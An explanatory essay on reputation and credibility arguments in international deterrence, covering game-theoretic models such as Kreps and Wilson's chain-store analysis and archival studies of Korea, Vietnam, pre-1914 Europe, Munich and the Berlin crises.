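# Reputation as a reason to stand firm: credibility arguments in deterrence, international crises and AI safety commitments

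## What a reputation argument claims and when it should work

A reputation argument is the claim that an act is worth its drawbacks because of what observers will later expect of the actor. Governments use it to justify fighting wars, refusing concessions and keeping promises that have become burdensome. American leaders reasoned this way about Vietnam in the 1960s. According to *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, an essay by Maeda Yuji for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, one major influence on the decision to go to war was the belief that, without American intervention, the US commitment against communism would lose credibility and the countries of the region would all turn communist at once. On this reasoning, the war mattered beyond Vietnam because governments elsewhere would draw conclusions from what the United States did there.

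Standing firm to protect a reputation brings immediate losses that are fairly easy to count. The benefit depends on how other people behave later, and it may consist of things they decide not to do. Maeda writes that during the Cold War the argument was so intuitive that people tended to accept it uncritically. Scholars began to attack it in earnest in the 1990s, and since about 2010 they have tested it with statistics and experiments as well as archives. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) reviewed several recent books and saw a step towards consensus that reputation matters in world politics under some conditions. They also judged that nobody can yet fully explain how observers draw their inferences.

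### Credibility, resolve and reputation

Credibility is how likely others think it is that an actor will carry out a particular threat or promise. The same government can have high credibility on one commitment and low credibility on another. For example, its threat to defend its own capital may be highly credible while its promise to defend a distant partner is not. Resolve is an actor's willingness to risk war, or accept other losses, to get what it wants. Outsiders cannot see resolve directly, and sometimes nobody can know it in advance. Maeda's example is the Cold War question of whether the United States would sacrifice Los Angeles for Berlin. Observers therefore look at what the actor did before.

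A reputation for resolve is what others believe about an actor's resolve because of its past behaviour. It is only one part of credibility, which also depends on military strength and on how much the actor has at stake. A threat can therefore be credible even if the actor has no record, and a threat from an actor with a fearsome record can be disbelieved because the actor lacks the means to carry it out. Because a reputation consists of observers' beliefs, it can be wrong, and it can persist long after the past behaviour has stopped being a good guide to what the actor will do.

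A reputation for reliability is what others believe about an actor's readiness to keep its promises, whereas a reputation for resolve concerns its readiness to fight. A government that attacks a neighbour in breach of a treaty shows both resolve and unreliability. A company that keeps a costly promise about the safety of its AI systems gives evidence of reliability but not of resolve. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler complain that research has concentrated on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation, so most of the theory and evidence concerns threats, and applying it to promises requires a further inference.

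Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by threatening a response, and compellence means pressing an adversary to act as one wishes. General deterrence discourages challenges before any crisis exists, while immediate deterrence stops a particular attack once a crisis has begun. Reputation arguments mostly appeal to general deterrence, since the hope is to prevent the next crisis. Deterrence and compellence both need to pair the threat with an assurance that the other side won't be harmed or exploited if it holds back or complies, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give way.

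### Costly signals and audience costs

An actor can also try to show its resolve inside a crisis, without relying on its record. Words alone do little, because a government with no intention of fighting can make the same threats as one that would fight. A costly signal is an act that a less committed actor would avoid because of the losses it brings or risks. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A sunk-cost signal, such as mobilising troops, imposes an immediate loss on the actor whatever happens next. A hand-tying signal harms the actor only if it later breaks its word, as when a president makes a public pledge that would be humiliating to abandon.

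Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a government pays for mobilisation whatever the outcome, and that mobilisation also makes fighting more attractive by raising the government's chance of winning. Bluffing was possible in Slantchev's model, which included both effects, but not in models with only one, so even an expensive signal does not always distinguish committed governments from uncommitted ones.

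The best-known way of tying hands is through the audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then retreating from it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing does better to back down early, so one who stays in as the penalty grows gives the opponent better evidence of being willing to fight. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* gives a compact version of the same idea, in which leaders who expect to be penalised for backing down start a crisis only if they place a high value on fighting,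 and the target can infer that they do.

Critics doubt that this happens often. Leaders can word a threat vaguely enough that they can back down later. Voters may care more about a policy's results than about whether it matches an earlier speech, and a foreign autocrat may not notice the domestic pressure.

Reputation is easy to confuse with audience costs, which make a threat credible within one crisis because people at home would punish a retreat. If the reputation argument is right, people abroad use what a leader or country did in one crisis to judge what it will do in the next. A leader can have a reputation without facing audience costs, or the reverse, although voters may punish a retreat partly because they believe it damages the country's reputation.

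### The three links

Maeda sets out the basic Cold War logic with three states. When Y provokes X, X takes a hard line and shows that it is willing to use force. Others conclude that X has strong resolve, so Y and a third state, Z, are less likely to challenge X later. Had X been conciliatory, Y and Z would have seen weakness and been more likely to challenge it. The economist Thomas Schelling's thesis of the interdependence of commitments holds that failing to honour one commitment lowers the credibility of the others. This thesis depends on Z judging X's resolve by how X responded to Y.

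*Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?* (Myrick and Wang 2026) separates that step into three claims, all of which must hold. The first is formation, meaning that Z updates its belief about X after watching what X did to Y. The second is transfer, meaning that Z applies the new belief to a different situation, the one in which Z itself might challenge X. The third is effect, meaning that Z acts differently as a result.

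Each link can fail on its own. Formation fails if Z expected X to behave as it did, or attributes the behaviour to circumstances. Transfer fails if Z thinks X cares far more or far less about the next dispute than the last one. There is no effect if Z never meant to challenge X, or wants the prize so badly that a somewhat higher risk of war would not change its decision.

A reputation argument needs all three links, but much of the evidence people offer for it bears on only one. A poll showing that foreigners thought less of a government after a retreat shows only that a reputation formed. A challenge that follows a retreat doesn't establish that the reputation had an effect, because the challenger may have had unrelated reasons. Even when all three links hold, the later losses avoided must still exceed the losses the act causes.

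### The chain-store paradox

Game theorists found this logic surprisingly hard to justify. Their standard example is a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its markets. In 1978 Reinhard Selten showed that in a simple version of the game, a fully rational store would not answer a competitor with ruinous price cuts, and fully rational competitors would not be frightened away. Economists had long supposed that such price cuts in one market would keep rivals out of the others.

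The payoffs here come from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), with "defender" and "challenger" in place of monopolist and entrant. A defender meets a fixed number of challengers, one after another, and everybody sees all the earlier moves. A challenger that stays out gets 0. If it enters, it gets b if the defender yields and b − 1 if the defender fights, where 0 < b < 1. With b = 0.5, a challenger that enters gains or loses 0.5. The defender gets a, where a > 1, if the challenger stays out, 0 if the defender yields and −1 if the defender fights.

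In the last round, the defender has no later challengers to deter, so it compares 0 for yielding with −1 for fighting and yields. The challenger foresees this and enters. In the round before, fighting would lower the defender's payoff by 1 and could not change what happens in the last round, so the defender yields again and the challenger enters again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so even with a hundred challengers, all of them enter and the defender never fights. Selten called this result a paradox because he did not think sensible people would play this way, and he looked for the explanation in the limits of human rationality.

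### How a small doubt restores reputation

Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational but made the challengers unsure what kind of defender they face. The defender is probably "weak", with the payoffs above, but there is a small chance that it is "strong", meaning that it does better in every round by fighting than by yielding. The defender knows which it is, and the challengers revise their estimate as they watch what it does.

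The analysis again starts with the last round, where a weak defender will yield and a strong one will fight. If the last challenger thinks the defender is strong with probability p, its expected payoff from entering is b − p, so it stays out when p is greater than b.

With two challengers left, a weak defender has a reason to fight some of the time, because a fight may scare off the last challenger. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough that seeing a fight raises the estimate from p to exactly b, where the last challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), this requires the total chance of a fight, counting both types of defender, to be p/b. The current challenger stays out if that chance is greater than b, or equivalently if p is greater than b². Repeating this reasoning shows that with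 n challengers left, the next one stays out when p is greater than bⁿ.

Suppose that b = 0.5 and that challengers begin with a 10% estimate that the defender is strong.

| Challengers left | Threshold (0.5 to the power n) | Estimate that the defender is strong | What the challenger does | What a weak defender does if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 0.031 or less | 0.10 | Stays out | Fights for certain |
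| Four | 0.0625 | 0.10 | Stays out | Fights with probability 7/9 |
| Three | 0.125 | 0.10 | Enters | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| Two, after one fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | Indifferent | Fights with probability 1/3 |
| One, after two fights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | Yields |

Every challenger stays out until three remain. If the defender yields once, the estimated chance that it is strong drops to zero, and every remaining challenger enters and meets no resistance. The initial chance of a strong defender can be far smaller than 10%. Kreps and Wilson note that at one in a thousand, challengers still stay out as long as more than ten rounds remain.

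A weak defender may fight early because doing so can deter many later challengers. Suppose there are 20 challengers, and the defender gains 2 from each round in which it goes unchallenged. If the first challenger enters by mistake and the defender yields, the other 19 all enter and the defender gains nothing more. If it fights, it loses 1, but the next 16 challengers stay out, which gains it 32. Fighting always loses it 1, while the number of challengers left to deter shrinks. Near the end, a fight gives only an even chance that the next challenger stays out. That chance is worth 1, the same as the loss from fighting, so a weak defender does equally well by fighting or yielding. In the last round, fighting has no benefit because there are no challengers left to deter.

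Early fights in this model do not improve the defender's reputation. When many rounds remain, weak and strong defenders would both fight, so observers learn nothing from a fight and their estimate of the chance that the defender is strong stays at 10%. Fights raise that estimate only late in the game, when a weak defender might well have yielded. Yielding reveals that the defender is weak. The model therefore supports, in far more situations, a leader's claim that retreat would destroy a reputation than the claim that standing firm will build one.

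There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Maeda reports that in an experiment by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter, pairs of respondents played a repeated deterrence game and gradually built up reputations for resolve. But a laboratory game like this repeats the same contest between the same two people, so it can't test whether a reputation earned in one situation carries over to a different one, which a real reputation argument has to establish.

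### What the model takes for granted

Kreps and Wilson assume that the same hidden trait governs every round, so the defender is either strong against all challengers or weak against all of them. This assumption builds the transfer link into the model. Governments, however, rarely face the same contest twice. A state that gives up a remote island may still fight for its capital, and observers know this. If they see only a one-in-five chance that two disputes test the same trait, a retreat in one lowers their estimate that the state is strong in the other from 10% to 8%. In the model, that estimate would fall to zero. The trait may also belong to a leader and be lost when that leader leaves office. Maeda treats the interaction between the reputations of states and individual leaders as an open question.

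The strictness of the assumption also makes a reputation more valuable. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation shatters easily in their model, and they remark that its power seems to grow with its fragility. A government whose reputation could survive an occasional retreat would have less reason to fight over every small thing.

In the model, challengers always see correctly whether the defender fought or yielded. In a real crisis, the two sides may strike a bargain that each describes as a victory, or one of them may concede in secret. Observers also interpret new behaviour in light of what they already believe, so the same act may look firm to one government and hesitant to another. In one variant of the model, the strong defender is one that has bound itself to fight, and challengers may misread whether it has done so. With this kind of error, the reputation effect breaks down and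 Selten's paradox returns.

The model also assumes that the defender knows the challengers' payoffs. Kreps and Wilson analyze what happens when the defender does not know how much a challenger wants the prize. A challenger whose b is greater than 1 gains by entering even if it is certain to meet resistance, so no reputation will keep it out. A weaker challenger can imitate that determined one, just as a weak defender imitates a strong one. When the same two parties meet repeatedly, both have reputations to protect, and the result is a game of chicken in which both keep fighting at a loss, each hoping that the other will give in first. Standing firm to protect a reputation then causes the conflict that the reputation was meant to prevent. This depends largely on whether the challenger expects to play again, because a challenger who plays only once has little reason to pretend to be tough.

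Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the reputation effect might survive even if every challenger knew the defender was weak, as long as each was unsure whether the others knew it.

The argument also works only if the future is long and the defender cares about it. If an unchallenged round is worth 2 and the defender values next year's payoff at less than a third of this year's, a weak defender gives in at the first challenge. A president near the end of a term may be in that position, as may a government facing a dispute unlike any it expects to meet again.

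The result also depends on two less obvious conditions. First, Kreps and Wilson get a unique prediction only by requiring that observers never think a defender weaker for having fought. Without that rule, they found another equilibrium in which observers treat fighting as a sign of weakness, so the defender yields. They reject this equilibrium as not very sensible, but it shows that rationality alone does not determine what people will infer from an act. Second, the result depends on the particular small doubt that the theorist builds into the model at the start. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a cleverly chosen doubt could produce almost any outcome, and they say that game theory offers no basis for choosing one. The model proves that a reputation argument can be sound, but whether it is sound in a given case depends on what the observers believed beforehand, which has to be established with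 evidence.

### Why the benefit is hard to see

When deterrence succeeds, there is no event to record. In the example with 20 challengers, nobody enters or fights for 17 rounds. The record of those rounds would show no sign of the reputation that deterred the challengers, and it would look the same if they had never wanted anything the defender had.

The challenges that occur are a poor sample for judging whether reputation works. In the model they all come in the last three rounds, when the reputation is worth least, so a scholar who studied only actual confrontations would conclude that reputation hardly ever works. Something similar happens in real crises. Fearon's companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), tests the conventional view that a state's threats work better the more the balance of power or interests favours it against a model of crisis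 signalling. Challengers can often see that balance before they start, so those who go ahead against a well-placed defender are likely to be unusually determined, and threats will often fail against them. A strong reputation could likewise prevent most crises and still do badly in the few that break out, so failures of immediate deterrence are weak evidence of whether general deterrence was working.

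Whether standing firm worked is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had backed down. If ten quiet years follow, supporters credit the firmness. If a challenge comes, they can say that backing down would have brought more. Critics can reply that the quiet years would have come anyway, or that backing down would have brought fewer challenges.

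Comparing governments that stood firm with governments that retreated is of limited help, because they did not choose at random. Todd Sechser, whose data on military threats Maeda describes, found that states tend to take a hard line to protect their reputation when they think further challenges are likely. The firmest states may therefore face more challenges afterwards than the others, even if their firmness prevented some. Scholars generally assume that reputations fade, but they do not know how fast or how steadily, which complicates the comparison further. Major powers also act somewhere almost every week, so it is seldom clear which of their acts an observer had in mind.

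Researchers have worked around these obstacles in several ways, each suited to a different link in the argument. Records of foreign leaders' private conversations can show whether they formed a belief about an actor and applied it in other situations, if the records survive and the speakers were candid. Counts of disputes over many decades can show whether challenges become more common after retreats, but not what the challengers were thinking. In experiments, researchers can make the missing comparison directly by telling one group that a government stood firm and another that it backed down, but the participants are seldom people who would decide whether to start a war.

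## Korea and Vietnam: going to war to protect a reputation

When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, no treaty obliged the United States to help. President Harry Truman sent forces anyway, and his public case rested largely on what would happen elsewhere if he did not. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1950), Truman said the free nations had learned from the 1930s that appeasement leads to further aggression and eventually war. He added that the invasion was a warning that similar attacks might come elsewhere in the world.

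His advisers had reasoned much the same way in private. A State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) describes their meeting on the evening of the invasion. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States had to draw the line somewhere and Korea was as good a place as any. Thomas Finletter, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the situation to the years between the two world wars and hoped that taking risks now would keep the peace.

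Reputation was one of several considerations. Admiral Forrest Sherman told the same meeting that Korea was a strategic threat to Japan, which would have been a reason to act even if no other government was watching. *Teaching With Documents*, a lesson from the US National Archives, describes growing pressure on Truman at home not to look soft on communism. These motives all favoured intervention, so we can't tell from the decision how much weight reputation carried.

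Truman was most concerned with what Soviet leaders would conclude about the United States from Korea. He assumed they would apply that conclusion to places such as Western Europe. His government also recognised that the Soviet Union had a reputation to protect. According to a second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson told congressional leaders on 27 June that the administration was avoiding any public challenge to Soviet prestige. Soviet leaders could then stay out of the war without appearing to back down.

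Truman's advisers accepted the argument before they knew what acting on it would require. At the first meeting, Bradley questioned using ground troops and the secretary of defense opposed it. Less than four weeks later, American soldiers were fighting a ground war and Truman wanted about $10 billion for a military build-up. By then he had told the world that Korea was a test, so a withdrawal would probably have done more damage than staying out would have.

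### Schelling on the interdependence of commitments

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling put this reasoning in general terms, beginning with the difference between defending a homeland and defending anywhere else. When Winston Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first calculated whether it was worth it. A threat to fight for distant territory is harder to believe, because many territories are not worth a war.

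Schelling answered that commitments were interdependent, so if the United States did not respond in one place, Soviet leaders would not believe that it would respond in another. A territory of little value could therefore be worth defending because of how its defense would shape those expectations. Elsewhere in the book, Schelling applied this to Korea, arguing that the United States had lost some 30,000 lives there to preserve its reputation and that the result was worth the loss.

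He cared most about the United States' reputation with Soviet leaders and, after them, with the Chinese communists. He thought it much less serious if Europeans or Latin Americans came to regard Americans as cowardly. His thesis is most plausible for continuing dealings with the same adversary, which has reason to remember how the last confrontation ended and will soon have a chance to use what it learned. This situation is also the closest to the chain-store model. His thesis gives weaker support to the idea that a retreat in one region would change the behaviour of governments everywhere.

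Schelling advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on the Vietnam War, although Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* calls the full extent of his involvement unclear.

### McNaughton's percentages

By March 1965 the United States was bombing North Vietnam and propping up the government of South Vietnam, which was losing to the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency backed by the North. On 24 March McNaughton drafted a memorandum, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), for Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara. He gave each American aim a weight:

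| Weight | Aim |
|---|---|
| 70% | Avoiding a humiliating defeat that would harm the American reputation as a guarantor |
| 20% | Keeping South Vietnam, and then neighbouring territory, out of Chinese hands |
| 10% | Giving the South Vietnamese a better and freer life |

McNaughton added that the United States should come out of the crisis without "unacceptable taint" from its methods. He wrote that helping a friend was not an aim, though it would be hard to stay if the South Vietnamese asked the Americans to leave.

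McNaughton did not explain how he had arrived at the percentages, and they are best read as a blunt statement of priorities. Still, if 70% of the purpose was to protect a reputation, most of the expected benefit depended on how people outside Vietnam would react, which he could only guess.

He named four audiences: the communists, who had to feel strong pressure; the South Vietnamese, whose morale had to be kept up; allies, who had to trust the United States as an "underwriter"; and the American public, who had to support the risks. An adversary would be judging American resolve, while an ally might care more about reliability and whether the United States chose its wars wisely.

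McNaughton thought that the United States could protect its reputation even if it lost, provided it emerged as a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy badly. People may still trust a doctor whose patient died after every treatment had failed. On this view, observers would likewise judge the United States more by its effort than by the result, and the casualties would work as a sunk-cost signal.

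The same memorandum includes a plan for failure that fits poorly with this reasoning. If defeat looked likely, McNaughton proposed publicising how unusual South Vietnam was, with its long porous borders, competing factions and lack of a national tradition. The United States might also use the next coup or anti-American outburst in Saigon as an occasion to leave. These steps were meant to break the transfer link by persuading other governments that they could infer little from Vietnam about what the United States would do for them. But if they could be persuaded of this after a defeat, they could perhaps be persuaded of it before a war. McNaughton did not explain why the United States had to fight first, writing only that the risk of humiliation from negotiating an exit at that point was "overwhelming".

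He also warned that once large American forces were in Vietnam, the government would find it difficult to withdraw them without admitting defeat. The deployment, meant to defend America's reputation, would therefore also put more of it at stake.

### Ball's dissent

George Ball, the under secretary of state, made the case for leaving early. In *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, which he sent to colleagues in late June 1965, he argued that officials had exaggerated how much a withdrawal would damage American power and prestige because they were anxious to build support for the war. He did not dismiss prestige or suggest giving up American leadership in the Cold War.

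Ball wrote that most of the world already knew that the government in Saigon was "a joke". He therefore expected friendly countries to conclude that the United States had more than kept its commitment if it left after a serious attempt to make the South Vietnamese govern themselves. He proposed giving Saigon's leaders a month to form a broadly representative government under civilian leadership and begin reforms. If they failed, the United States would tell them that it could not maintain even its existing level of help. He expected problems in the short term, especially in Thailand, but believed that diplomacy and aid could contain them.

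Ball thought this chance would soon disappear. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) warned that heavy casualties would begin an almost irreversible process, after which the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. He considered humiliation more likely than success, even after "terrible costs", and preferred a limited loss of prestige now to a much larger one later. His emphasis on the damage that fighting can do resembles the political scientist Schwartz's later theory that fighting can lower a reputation for resolve.

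Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the opposite advice in a paper dated 1 July (*Paper by Secretary of State Rusk*). He wrote that the central American objective was to prevent North Vietnam from taking over the South by force. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war, quote his argument that the integrity of the American commitment was "the principal pillar of peace throughout the world". If that commitment became unreliable, Rusk argued, the communist world would draw conclusions that would almost certainly lead to a catastrophic war. On that view, it made sense to accept some risk of a general war in Vietnam to prevent a greater risk elsewhere.

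*Notes of Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that President Lyndon Johnson asked Ball on 21 July whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger, and whether breaking the word of three presidents would destroy its credibility. Ball replied that it would be worse for the world's mightiest power to prove unable to defeat guerrillas.

In the discussion that followed, the participants were unusually specific about whose judgment of the United States they had in mind. Ball thought that Western Europeans cared about American troops in Berlin but did not think troops in Vietnam affected their own security. Citing Edwin Reischauer, the American ambassador in Tokyo, he said that the Japanese would rather the United States cut its losses than fight a long war. Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, answered that Japan's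 prime minister fully supported American policy and compared withdrawal to the West's failure to resist Hitler at Munich. Rusk said that if the communists found that the United States would not see its commitment through, he did not know where they would stop.

Johnson asked whether leaving Korea would be like leaving Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said the two were not comparable, because only Korea had a settled status quo. Bundy favoured escalation, but he distinguished between commitments just as Ball expected foreign governments to.

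Johnson chose to escalate that month. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, he lists among his reasons the promises of earlier presidents and the bitter debate he expected at home if Southeast Asia fell. As with Truman, concern about foreign observers and concern about voters both favored military action.

### What neither side could know

The two sides agreed that credibility mattered but disagreed about whether withdrawing or fighting would damage it more. Let W be the credibility lost by withdrawing in 1965, D the credibility lost by defeat after a long war, and q the chance of success. If success would not damage credibility, the expected loss from fighting is (1 − q) × D, so fighting protects credibility better than withdrawing only if this is less than W.

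According to the Pentagon Papers, McNaughton in July put the chance of a "win" by 1968 at 50-50, even with 200,000 to 400,000 American troops. If anything short of a win counted as a defeat, fighting to protect credibility made sense only if a later defeat would do less than twice as much damage as an early withdrawal. If it would do five times as much, the chance of success had to be above 80%. But if McNaughton was right about the good doctor, and a hard-fought defeat would do less damage than an early exit, fighting would protect credibility better than withdrawing, however poor the odds. The calculation leaves out the lives lost, a serious omission in any decision about going to war.

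Nobody could measure W or D. To support their position, Johnson's advisers needed to know that particular governments would treat an early withdrawal as evidence about other American commitments and act on it. Rusk predicted ruin without saying which country would attack where. Ball needed to know that allies would accept his distinction between a failing government in Saigon and their own. He had a report about Japanese opinion and a plausible view of the Europeans, but no comparable evidence about Moscow, Beijing or Hanoi. Both sides were also guessing how long the war would last and how observers would interpret an outcome between victory and defeat.

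Ball's military forecast proved much better. The war killed more than 58,000 Americans, according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007), and ended in defeat. That does not prove him right about credibility, but one can ask what the main adversary concluded from the defeat.

### What Soviet leaders concluded

The political scientist Ted Hopf studied this question in *Peripheral Visions* (1994), which examines Soviet reactions to American successes and failures in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. He read the public speeches and articles of Soviet leaders, and the writings of Soviet foreign-policy specialists and journalists, to find what lessons they drew from each episode about American resolve, American allies and the prospects for revolution elsewhere. He could then compare those lessons with deterrence theory's predictions. If American officials had been right,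 a defeat in Vietnam should have led Soviet leaders to expect weakness in places that mattered far more, such as Europe and Japan.

Hopf found little sign of this. American defeats made Soviet leaders more optimistic about revolutionary movements in the Third World. But they did not conclude that the United States would abandon its commitments in Europe or Northeast Asia, which American leaders had gone to war partly to protect.

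Public statements are imperfect evidence of private beliefs. Soviet leaders had ideological reasons to present history as moving their way, which strengthens Hopf's finding, because propagandists should have been eager to announce that the Americans would no longer defend anyone. But Soviet leaders also had diplomatic reasons to be tactful when they wanted agreements with Washington. This weakens the finding, since a leader who privately doubted the American commitment to Europe might have had good reason to keep quiet.

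The finding is also consistent with a narrower reputation argument. The Soviet Union supported Cuban forces in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, and it may have expected less American resistance there because of Vietnam. But Soviet leaders did not need to infer the American response from Vietnam, because they had more direct evidence. In December 1975, for example, the US Senate voted to cut off covert aid to the American-backed side in Angola.

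### The *Mayaguez*

American leaders tried to repair the damage before research of this kind was done. On 12 May 1975, less than two weeks after Saigon fell, forces of Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized the *Mayaguez*, an American container ship with a crew of about 40. In meetings with President Gerald Ford, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger pressed for a forceful response, partly because he feared that other governments, including North Korea's, would see restraint as further proof of American weakness.

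Ford also had more immediate reasons to act. He wanted to get the crew back and avoid a repeat of 1968, when North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* and held its crew for 11 months. But concern with reputation was a reason to use visible force quickly rather than wait to see whether diplomacy would work.

On 15 May US Marines landed on the island of Koh Tang, where they expected to find the crew. The crew was elsewhere, and the Cambodians released them that same morning. Cambodian radio had announced the ship's release at about the time the landing began, so the landing probably did not cause that decision, although earlier American air attacks on Cambodian boats may have. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand during the preparations.

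Ford's approval rating rose by 11 points in the Gallup poll, which is evidence of how American voters reacted, not of how North Korea did. Thailand's government formally protested in 1975 because the United States had used a Thai base for the operation against its wishes. Ball had singled out Thailand in 1965 as the country most likely to cause trouble for the United States after a withdrawal from Vietnam.

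## Europe before 1914, Hitler and Berlin: searching the archives for reputations

Hopf worked mainly from what Soviet leaders and experts said in public. Two other political scientists, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, studied crises for which governments' internal papers survive, and looked at what officials told one another about the other side's willingness to fight. Both concluded, for different reasons, that a country should not go to war for the sake of its reputation. Mercer thought observers do form reputations, but in a lopsided way that makes retreat less harmful than leaders fear. Press found that leaders in a crisis paid little attention to the other side's record.

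### Character and circumstances

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, tested deterrence theory against an argument from social psychology. People can explain someone's behaviour by character or by circumstances. Only an explanation by character can support a reputation, because character lasts into the next dispute and circumstances usually change. German officials have a reason to expect another retreat if they think Russia backed down because its leaders are timid, but not if they think it did so because its army was in disarray that year.

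Mercer proposed that the choice between these explanations depends on what the observer wanted. People put unwelcome behaviour down to character and welcome behaviour down to circumstances, which may include their own pressure. Governments generally want their adversaries to back down and their allies to stand firm, so he could derive four predictions:

| Who acts | What it does | How the observer explains it | Reputation that can form |
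|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Stands firm (unwelcome) | Character | Resolve |
| Adversary | Backs down (welcome) | Circumstances | None |
| Ally | Stands firm (welcome) | Circumstances | None |
| Ally | Backs down (unwelcome) | Character | Weakness |

Deterrence theory, by contrast, expects states that stand firm to gain a reputation for resolve and states that retreat to lose it, whoever is watching. The two theories therefore disagree only about adversaries that back down and allies that stand firm. Evidence that an adversary gained a reputation for resolve by fighting would fit both.

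If Mercer is right, Schelling and the American officials who worried most about Soviet opinion in the 1960s focused on the wrong audience. Soviet leaders would have welcomed a retreat and attributed it to the particular circumstances of Vietnam, while allies who wanted the United States to stay might have decided that it was unreliable or weak. An ally that wanted the Americans to leave would not have drawn that conclusion, so it would matter a good deal whether Ball or Lodge was right about Japanese opinion.

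### Three crises before the First World War

Mercer examined three crises among the European powers. In the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, Germany challenged French plans to dominate Morocco but accepted a settlement that largely favoured France. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, and Russia objected for months before giving way under German pressure. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir, then accepted French control of Morocco in exchange for territory in central Africa.

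These crises suit the test because the same governments confronted each other again within a few years. After each retreat, the winners could have predicted another one, but Mercer found that they seldom did. Adversaries could gain a reputation for resolve but rarely got one for weakness, and allies that stood firm got little credit for it.

The Bosnian crisis also shows why this evidence is hard to interpret. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and gone through a revolution, and its army was unfit to fight. A German official who attributed Russia's retreat to these circumstances may have seen what he wanted to see, as Mercer's theory implies, or he may have been right. A rational observer would also have expected Russia to behave differently once it had rearmed. So the absence of a reputation for weakness counts against the strong form of deterrence theory, but it does not show that wishful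 thinking caused it.

Observers do not always explain welcome behaviour by circumstances, either. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) challenges Mercer's theory using militant Islamists' perceptions of American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s. It argues that bias can lead people to see weakness in an enemy's retreat, even one they wanted, and can prevent them from seeing resolve when the enemy stands firm. A government facing such an adversary harms its reputation by retreating but does not improve it by fighting.

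Mercer's practical conclusion, that a reputation is not worth fighting for, also goes somewhat beyond his four predictions, which allow a country to gain a reputation for resolve by standing firm against an adversary. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) distinguishes this from the view of other critics, who see no value in a record of either firmness or retreat. Mercer's theory does undercut the more common argument that a country must fight to avoid looking weak to its enemies. If they would not think it weak after a retreat, fighting might improve its reputation with them but is not needed to protect it.

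### Press's two hypotheses

In his doctoral thesis *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press asked whether leaders use an adversary's record at all when they judge its threats. He compared two hypotheses. Under the "reputation hypothesis", leaders judge a threat by whether the adversary carried out earlier ones. Under the "power/interests" hypothesis, they judge it by whether the adversary has the forces to carry it out now and enough at stake to want to.

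If reputation matters, the records should show officials citing an adversary's earlier retreats when they predict what it will do, and judging it less credible each time it fails to act on a threat. If power and interests matter, the records should show officials discussing troops, weapons and stakes, and judging credibility by the balance between the two sides, even when the adversary has a long history of bluffing.

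In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press applied the test to German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. But Britain and France also gave way to Germany in those years, most famously at Munich in September 1938, when they agreed to let it take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Both hypotheses therefore predict that Allied credibility would fall. To choose between them, Press had to rely on the reasons German leaders gave.

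The retreat at Munich also changed the military balance. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications, and in March 1939 Germany occupied most of what remained of the country, including important arms factories. Standing firm in 1938 might therefore have preserved Allied credibility by preserving military strength. This reason to resist does not depend on reputation, because it would apply even if no German drew a conclusion about British character.

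### Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba

The hypotheses make opposite predictions about the Soviet Union between 1958 and 1962, so Press's evidence from those years is more telling. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany, become a "free city". According to George and Smoke (1974), he gave the Western powers six months to reach an agreement, after which he would hand control of access to the city to East Germany. He let the deadline pass without carrying out the threat, then set another in 1961 and dropped that too.

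Press found that Soviet credibility grew over the period, as the power/interests hypothesis predicts. If leaders judged threats by the record, American and British officials should have taken Khrushchev less seriously each time. *Red lines and red herrings* (2013), an article Press wrote with Jennifer Lind, reports that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 many of the same Americans were convinced that forceful action against Cuba would bring an immediate Soviet attack on Berlin. According to the article, NATO leaders did not focus on the past, but asked whether Khrushchev could carry out his current threat and whether doing so would serve his interests.

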